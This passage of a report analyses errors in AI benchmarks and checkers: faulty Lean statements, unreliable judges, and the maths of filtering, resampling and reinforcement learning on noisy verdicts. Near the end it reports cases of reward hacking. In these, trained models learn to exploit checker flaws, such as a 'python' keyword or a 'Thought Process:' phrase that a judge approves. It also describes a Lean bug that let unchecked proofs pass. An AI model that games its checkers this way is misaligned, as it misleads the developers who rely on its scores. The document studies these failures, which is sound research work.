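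One of the false theorems in FormalMath compares the set M of numbers a² + 1 with the set N of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. The second formula equals (b − 2)² + 1, so N contains all of M and also the number 1. In Lean, b² − 4b becomes 0 when b is 1, 2 or 3, so N contains only 5, 10, 17 and so on. It no longer contains 2, which is in M, so nobody can prove the theorem.

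An older CombiBench problem had contradictory conditions in its Lean version, so a model could prove the conclusion, or anything else, in a few lines. The problem concerned an infinite periodic word whose shortest period is N, and the Lean version required that no number below N be a period. It failed to exclude 0, which counts as a period because shifting a word by 0 places never changes it.

Mistranslations are harder to count, and the study gives examples instead of a total. In miniF2F, one problem is to prove an inequality and find the cases in which the two sides are equal, but some Lean versions include only the inequality. The researchers tried using models to find such errors in 92 problems whose answers they knew. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its flags were correct, so people would still have to review every flag.

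To measure how defects affect scores, Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements with proven defects. Two small proof-writing models, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B, had proved none of the original statements but proved 3 and 2 of the corrected ones, respectively. False theorems therefore lower a model's score, though the effect was small for models this weak. Repairing ProofNet statements that were weaker than the original problems, by contrast, lowered the models' scores.

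Faulty checking can raise scores even when the formal statements are right. Because of a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0, a file that used the command `apply?` could finish without an error even though Lean had never checked the theorem. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. The error can also be in the statement. The Lean system Aristotle solved a formal version of a problem posed by Paul Erdős, but that version was weaker than Erdős had intended, which nobody had noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

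### Better models, larger shares of false errors

As with GPT-5.2's grading of Lean translations, false errors make up a larger share of measured errors when a model makes few real ones. Suppose a benchmark marks every answer wrong on 5% of its problems and grades the rest perfectly. Correct answers then make up about 7% of the measured errors for a model that is really wrong 40% of the time, and about 83% for a model that is really wrong 1% of the time.

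*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) examined older benchmarks on which models already scored close to 100%. On most of them, more than half of the models' apparent errors came from wrong labels or bad questions.

The models that judge answers can also become outdated as the models they grade improve. Ballon and colleagues graded five models on a cleaned version of Omni-MATH with its original judge and with GPT-5 mini. The two judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, and mathematicians examined 100 of these. In 14 cases, the problem or its reference answer was faulty. In the others, the original judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, mostly because it treated equal expressions as different. The choice of judge mattered most on the hardest problems, and Gemini 3 Pro ranked first only when GPT-5 mini was the judge.

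Hard benchmarks can contain many errors too. FrontierMath consists of original problems that can take a specialist hours or days. Epoch AI, which runs it, once estimated from a random sample of second reviews that about 1 in 20 problems had errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set. Expert reviewers had evidently missed most of the errors, probably because finding them can require solving the problem again.

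### Questions to ask about a published rate

A reader first needs to know which version of a benchmark the researchers used. Researchers often don't say which version of miniF2F they tested, and a SciCode score from before the benchmark was corrected means something quite different from one after. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that errors from GSM8K reappear in later benchmarks built from it.

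A benchmark's results are also easier to trust if someone able to redo the problems has examined both the failures and the successes. Reviewing only the failures can reveal right answers that the benchmark rejected, but not wrong ones that it accepted, so it can only lower the reported error rate. *Veritas* (2026) tested for wrongly accepted answers by deleting one piece of the reference repair in each of 106 software tasks from a benchmark called DeepSWE. In 36 of the tasks, the incomplete repair still received full marks. Yin and colleagues removed 45 of 267 tasks from VerifierBench because the original checkers were faulty.

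The error rate an audit finds also depends on how the reviewers chose their sample. OpenAI looked at tasks that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed tasks it found make up about 16% of all 500, which is a minimum because the audit didn't cover the rest. Keeping only problems that models fail has a similar effect, because it also keeps the problems with wrong reference answers. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports this for image benchmarks.

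Finally, the measured error rate should be well above the share of problems known to be faulty. If a model fails 4% of a benchmark and reviewers have found defects in 5% of its problems, the 4% is weak evidence about the model until someone has read those failures. Faulty problems can also distort comparisons between models. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench tasks that were almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description never mentioned, and the model recalled it from the project's release notes.

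## How checker errors limit the systems that rely on them

When a checker misgrades an answer in a benchmark, the published score is slightly off. The same mistake in a pipeline can do more damage, because the model may build on a wrong answer that the checker accepted, or a developer may train the model on it. Simple formulas give a rough estimate of the damage, but most assume that errors are independent.

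### Chains of steps

Suppose a calculation has ten steps, all of which must be right, and each step is independently right 95% of the time. The whole calculation is then right about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). With 100 steps, it is right about 0.6% of the time.

Retrying helps only when the pipeline detects an error. If half of the wrong steps crash and the model redoes each crashed step once, each step succeeds with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.95 ≈ 0.974, and all ten succeed with probability 0.77. Unlimited retries barely improve on this, because nearly all the remaining errors never caused a crash. If the pipeline detects 90% of wrong steps instead of half, a single retry raises the probability that all ten succeed to 0.93.

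Checking early also saves a lot of work. With a perfect checker after every step, a model needs to attempt about 105 steps to finish a 100-step calculation. If it can check only the final result, it has to run the whole calculation about 169 times on average, or nearly 17,000 steps.

Errors in real calculations tend to occur together. For example, if each step is right 99% of the time on half of the problems and 91% on the other half, the average is still 95%, but the probability that all ten steps of a calculation are right is 0.65, compared with 0.60 if each step were right 95% of the time on every problem. This correlation makes long chains slightly more reliable but retries less useful.

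### Filtering solutions

Many pipelines generate several solutions and keep those that a checker accepts. Let p be the share of solutions that are right, t the share of right solutions that the checker accepts, and f the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. (In the earlier formulas for judges and benchmarks, f stood for false rejections.) Of all solutions, pt are right and accepted, and (1 − p)f are wrong and accepted. The share of accepted solutions that are right is therefore

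pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

For the checkers that GPT-6 Astra wrote in the experiment by Yin and colleagues, t was 0.674 and f was at most 0.054 (1 minus the true negative rate). The true value of f may be lower, because a checker that crashed on a wrong solution got no credit for rejecting it, although it didn't accept it either. These rates come from agent tasks, so they are only an illustration for mathematics and science. With f = 0.054, this is what happens to 1,000 solutions:

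| | 30% of solutions are right | 5% of solutions are right |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted | 202 | 34 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 38 | 51 |
| Share of accepted solutions that are right | 84% | 40% |

The same checker is useful on moderately hard problems and unreliable on very hard ones. Acceptance multiplies the odds that a solution is right by t/f, the rate at which the checker accepts right solutions divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Here that ratio is about 12.5, so if p, the share of solutions that are right before checking, is below about 7%, most accepted solutions are wrong. For 90% of accepted solutions to be right when p is 5%, f would have to fall to about 0.4%.

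The checkers that rejected every solution don't affect this share, because they reduce t and f by the same factor. Without them, t was about 0.97 and f about 0.08 in the separate batch of 222 checkers described earlier. With p = 5%, this gives a share of 39%, almost the same as before, but the pipeline would accept about 50% more solutions.

The formula gives another reason to check each step of a long calculation. Suppose a checker with these rates could judge single steps and final results equally well. If it judged only the result of the 100-step calculation, where p is 0.6%, 7% of accepted results would be right. If it instead checked every step, and the model redid each rejected step until the checker accepted it, 99.6% of accepted steps would be right, and the whole calculation would be right 66% of the time.

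Checker errors become a bigger problem as a search for new results goes on, because the easy results run out and a smaller share of new proposals is right. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on discovery with AI, shows that even a small false acceptance rate can then mean that most of what a system adds to its store of knowledge is wrong. If the system also uses that store to generate its next proposals, the share that is right may fall further.

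### Trying again until something passes

It is tempting to think that enough attempts will make up for a mediocre checker. On a given problem, more attempts do make it more likely that the checker accepts something, but they don't change the probability that the accepted answer is right. Each attempt is a new draw with the same p, t and f, so an answer accepted on the hundredth attempt is as likely to be right as one accepted on the first. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the probability of ending up with a right answer after N attempts:

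pt/A × (1 − (1 − A)^N), where A = pt + (1 − p)f.

A is the probability that the checker accepts a single attempt. With p = 5% and the same checker as before, the formula gives:

| Attempts | Right answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4% | 5.1% | 91.5% |
| 10 | 23.3% | 35.5% | 41.1% |
| 50 | 39.2% | 59.6% | 1.2% |

Pass@50 for the same problem would be 92%, so a high Pass@k can greatly overstate what a user would get from this pipeline.

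*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed the effect of this ceiling on models of the time. The study used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests as the checker, and larger test sets to decide which programs were correct. Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the checker. For some models, programs that passed were correct less often than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, so no number of attempts could have brought those models up to GPT-4o's accuracy.

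They also calculated the best number of attempts when a wrong program does harm. This number was often below ten, even if computation was free. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number was at most five for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in that comparison. For some models, including Code Llama, it was much higher when wrong programs did little harm.

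The limit on useful attempts arises because problems differ in difficulty. The model solves the easy ones early, so the problems still open after several rejections are mostly hard, and wrong answers are more common among those that pass. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with figures based on Llama 3.1 8B. In their example, 58% of problems are easy, and the model gets them right 87% of the time. It gets the rest right 13% of the time. The tests accept every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Of the programs that first pass on a given attempt, the share that are right is then:

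| Attempt | Share right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 84% |
| 2 | 58% |
| 3 | 42% |
| 4 | 38% |

If a wrong program does C times as much harm as a right one does good, another attempt is worthwhile only if this share is above C/(1 + C). When the harm and good are equal (C = 1), the threshold is 50%, so the model should stop after two attempts. It should stop after one attempt at C = 4 and make none at C = 10.

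Later tests support the ceiling. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 12 small models solve problems and judge the answers, in all 144 pairings of solver and judge, with up to ten attempts per problem. They predicted the gain from resampling by subtracting the solver's accuracy without a judge from the share of accepted answers that were right. The prediction matched the observed gains better with ten attempts than with three, as expected if it is a limit that the gains approach with more attempts.

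Iyengar reports the share of wrong programs that pass the tests (f), while Stroebl and colleagues report the share of passing programs that are wrong, so their results don't contradict each other. On HumanEval, Iyengar found that 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs passed the original tests, compared with 1.5% of those from the much weaker Vicuna-7B. Across 17 models, f rose almost perfectly in line with accuracy. But if the weak model were right 10% of the time and the strong one 90% (made-up figures), and the tests accepted every right program, 12% of the weak model's passing programs would be wrong and only 3% of the strong model's. A strong model's mistakes are probably harder to catch because its wrong programs are nearly right, but it makes far fewer of them.

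A developer therefore has to measure t and f again after changing the model. Iyengar shows that a small labelled trial is enough for planning how to use models and checks. A planner based on such trials chose the models, the number of attempts and the amount of checking. It came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight on every benchmark, while each fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, fell at least 2.5 points short of that choice on at least one benchmark.

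### When a false rejection costs more

When each attempt takes little compute, a strict checker can be a good choice, because a false rejection only means trying again. Suppose a checker accepts just 10% of right answers but only 0.1% of wrong ones. With p = 5%, 84% of accepted answers would be right, compared with 40% for the checker above. The model would need an average of about 168 attempts to get an answer accepted, instead of 12.

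With a single attempt, the same strictness does harm. In one of Iyengar's tests, a language model judged repairs that an agent had made to real software. With one repair per task, discarding those that the judge thought more likely wrong than right lowered the share of solved tasks from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge also discarded correct repairs and the agent had no others. The best plan was to use no filter with one attempt, a lenient one with two, and a stricter one from four upwards. (This counts a wrong repair as no worse than none. If wrong repairs do damage, filtering may be worthwhile even with one attempt.)

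False rejections also matter more if a person will examine what the checker accepts. In the example with p = 5%, that person would read 85 solutions instead of 1,000 and find 34 of the 50 right ones. The 51 false acceptances would take some time to read, but the 16 right solutions the checker rejected would be lost. This kind of review works well for counterexamples, which are quick to confirm, and less well for long proofs. If the accepted answers go straight into later calculations, a false acceptance usually does more harm than a false rejection.

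Retrying doesn't help if the checker rejects every right answer to a problem, as the faulty checkers in the experiment by Yin and colleagues did. The model could make a thousand attempts without the checker accepting any, or it could eventually find a wrong answer that passes.

### Training on a checker's verdicts

Developers also use checkers to train models. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each problem, the checker scores each answer 1 or 0, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. The checker's errors therefore affect what the model learns.

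Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how. A right answer gets an average score of t and a wrong one an average score of f, so right answers score higher by

J = t − f.

The training method they studied, GRPO, also divides the scores by their standard deviation within the group, σ. In the simplest version of their model, with one type of right answer and one type of wrong answer, the probability p of a right answer changes at the rate

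dp/dτ = η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)², where σ² = A(1 − A).

Here τ is training time, η is the learning rate and A is again the share of answers that the checker accepts. Every factor except J is positive, so the model improves if J is positive and gets worse if J is negative, which happens when the checker accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. If J is zero, the verdicts contain no information and nothing changes on average. Because of the factor p², learning is very slow on problems the model almost never solves.

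To test this, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems, with eight answers per problem. They took the verdicts of real tests and flipped some at random to produce the values of t and f they wanted. The model solved about 12.8% of 594 separate problems before training, and these percentages after it, averaged over five runs:

| J | Right answers accepted (t) | Wrong answers accepted (f) | Solved after training |
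|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |

The direction changed at J = 0, as predicted. Rad and colleagues also predict that any positive J eventually leads to the same accuracy, so errors only slow the model down. The experiment can't confirm this because training stopped after two passes through the problems, when the models trained with errors were still behind. The prediction also assumes that developers don't add a common penalty for moving too far from the original model. With that penalty, errors also lower the final accuracy.

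The two rows with J = 0.3 differ because σ differs. With p = 12.8%, J/σ is 1.56 when the checker makes only false rejections and 0.68 when it makes only false acceptances, so learning should start more than twice as fast in the first case. The formula implies that false acceptances slow learning more than false rejections do while the model is usually wrong, and less once it is usually right.

A high J doesn't mean that most accepted answers are right. For GPT-6 Astra's checkers, J is at least 0.62, but with p = 5%, about 60% of the accepted answers were wrong in the example above. Filtering raises the share of right answers by

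p(1 − p)J / A,

so a positive J guarantees only that accepted answers are right more often than unfiltered ones, here 40% instead of 5%. The strict checker that accepted 10% of right answers and 0.1% of wrong ones has a J of only 0.099, but 84% of the answers it accepts are right. A developer who wants to use the accepted answers directly should therefore look at p and the ratio t/f, not at J.

The theory also assumes that the checker's errors are random, but a model can learn to cause errors that follow a pattern. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in this kind of training and concluded that the type of error matters more than its rate. In one experiment they describe, by Egashira and colleagues, the checker wrongly accepted any answer that contained the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with a correct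 checker. In another, by Zhao and colleagues, 94% of a model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which a language model acting as judge tended to approve.

J may be close to 1 when such training begins, because the model rarely produces the phrase that fools the checker. As the model produces the phrase more often, f rises and J falls. Measuring a checker's error rates only before training can therefore miss the most harmful errors.

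Random errors are usually much less harmful, although their effect depends on the model. In one reviewed study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a set of competition problems when 40% of the problems had reversed scores, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with only 30% reversed. J was still 0.4 in that case, so a positive J does not guarantee that a model will avoid collapse.

### Errors that several checkers share

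A second checker can help a great deal, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a pipeline keeps an answer only if two checkers accept it, both with t = 0.674 and f = 0.054. With p = 5%, one checker alone gives 40% right answers among those accepted. If the two checkers err independently on each answer, both accept a right answer with probability t² and a wrong one with probability f², and the share rises to 89%. If their verdicts have a correlation of 0.5 on right answers and also on wrong answers, the share is only 51%. If they always agree, it stays at 40%.

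Judgments by language models are often strongly correlated. In Iyengar's data, at least six of eight models accepted a third of the wrong answers to one set of competition problems. Replacing a single judgment with a majority vote of nine raised the share of right answers accepted from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. Because the share of wrong answers accepted grew proportionally more, accepted answers became slightly less reliable overall. On a set of difficult science questions, however, voting reduced false acceptances by a quarter and raised final accuracy by up to 4.8 points. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine judges were worth only about two independent ones.

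A model is also a poor judge of answers that resemble its own. Lu and colleagues tested 21 instruction-trained models as both solvers and judges, and the stronger ones were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models of the same family. The gains were largest when a model judged answers from a different family. These were open models from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect may have changed.

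*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes using AI agents for research in economic theory, gives two examples of errors that its checks would miss. One is a false lemma that both the model proposing a result and the model checking it treat as true. The other is a numerical test that may confirm a claim by chance because it was run with only one random seed. Rerunning the test with new seeds would help, but asking the same model to reread the lemma might not.

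Finally, t and f vary with problem difficulty. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a checker without reference answers rejected 0.6% of right answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49% of those to the hardest quarter. The share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the models it judged became stronger. A developer who puts average rates into the formulas will therefore tend to overestimate how reliable accepted answers are on the hardest problems, where p is already low.
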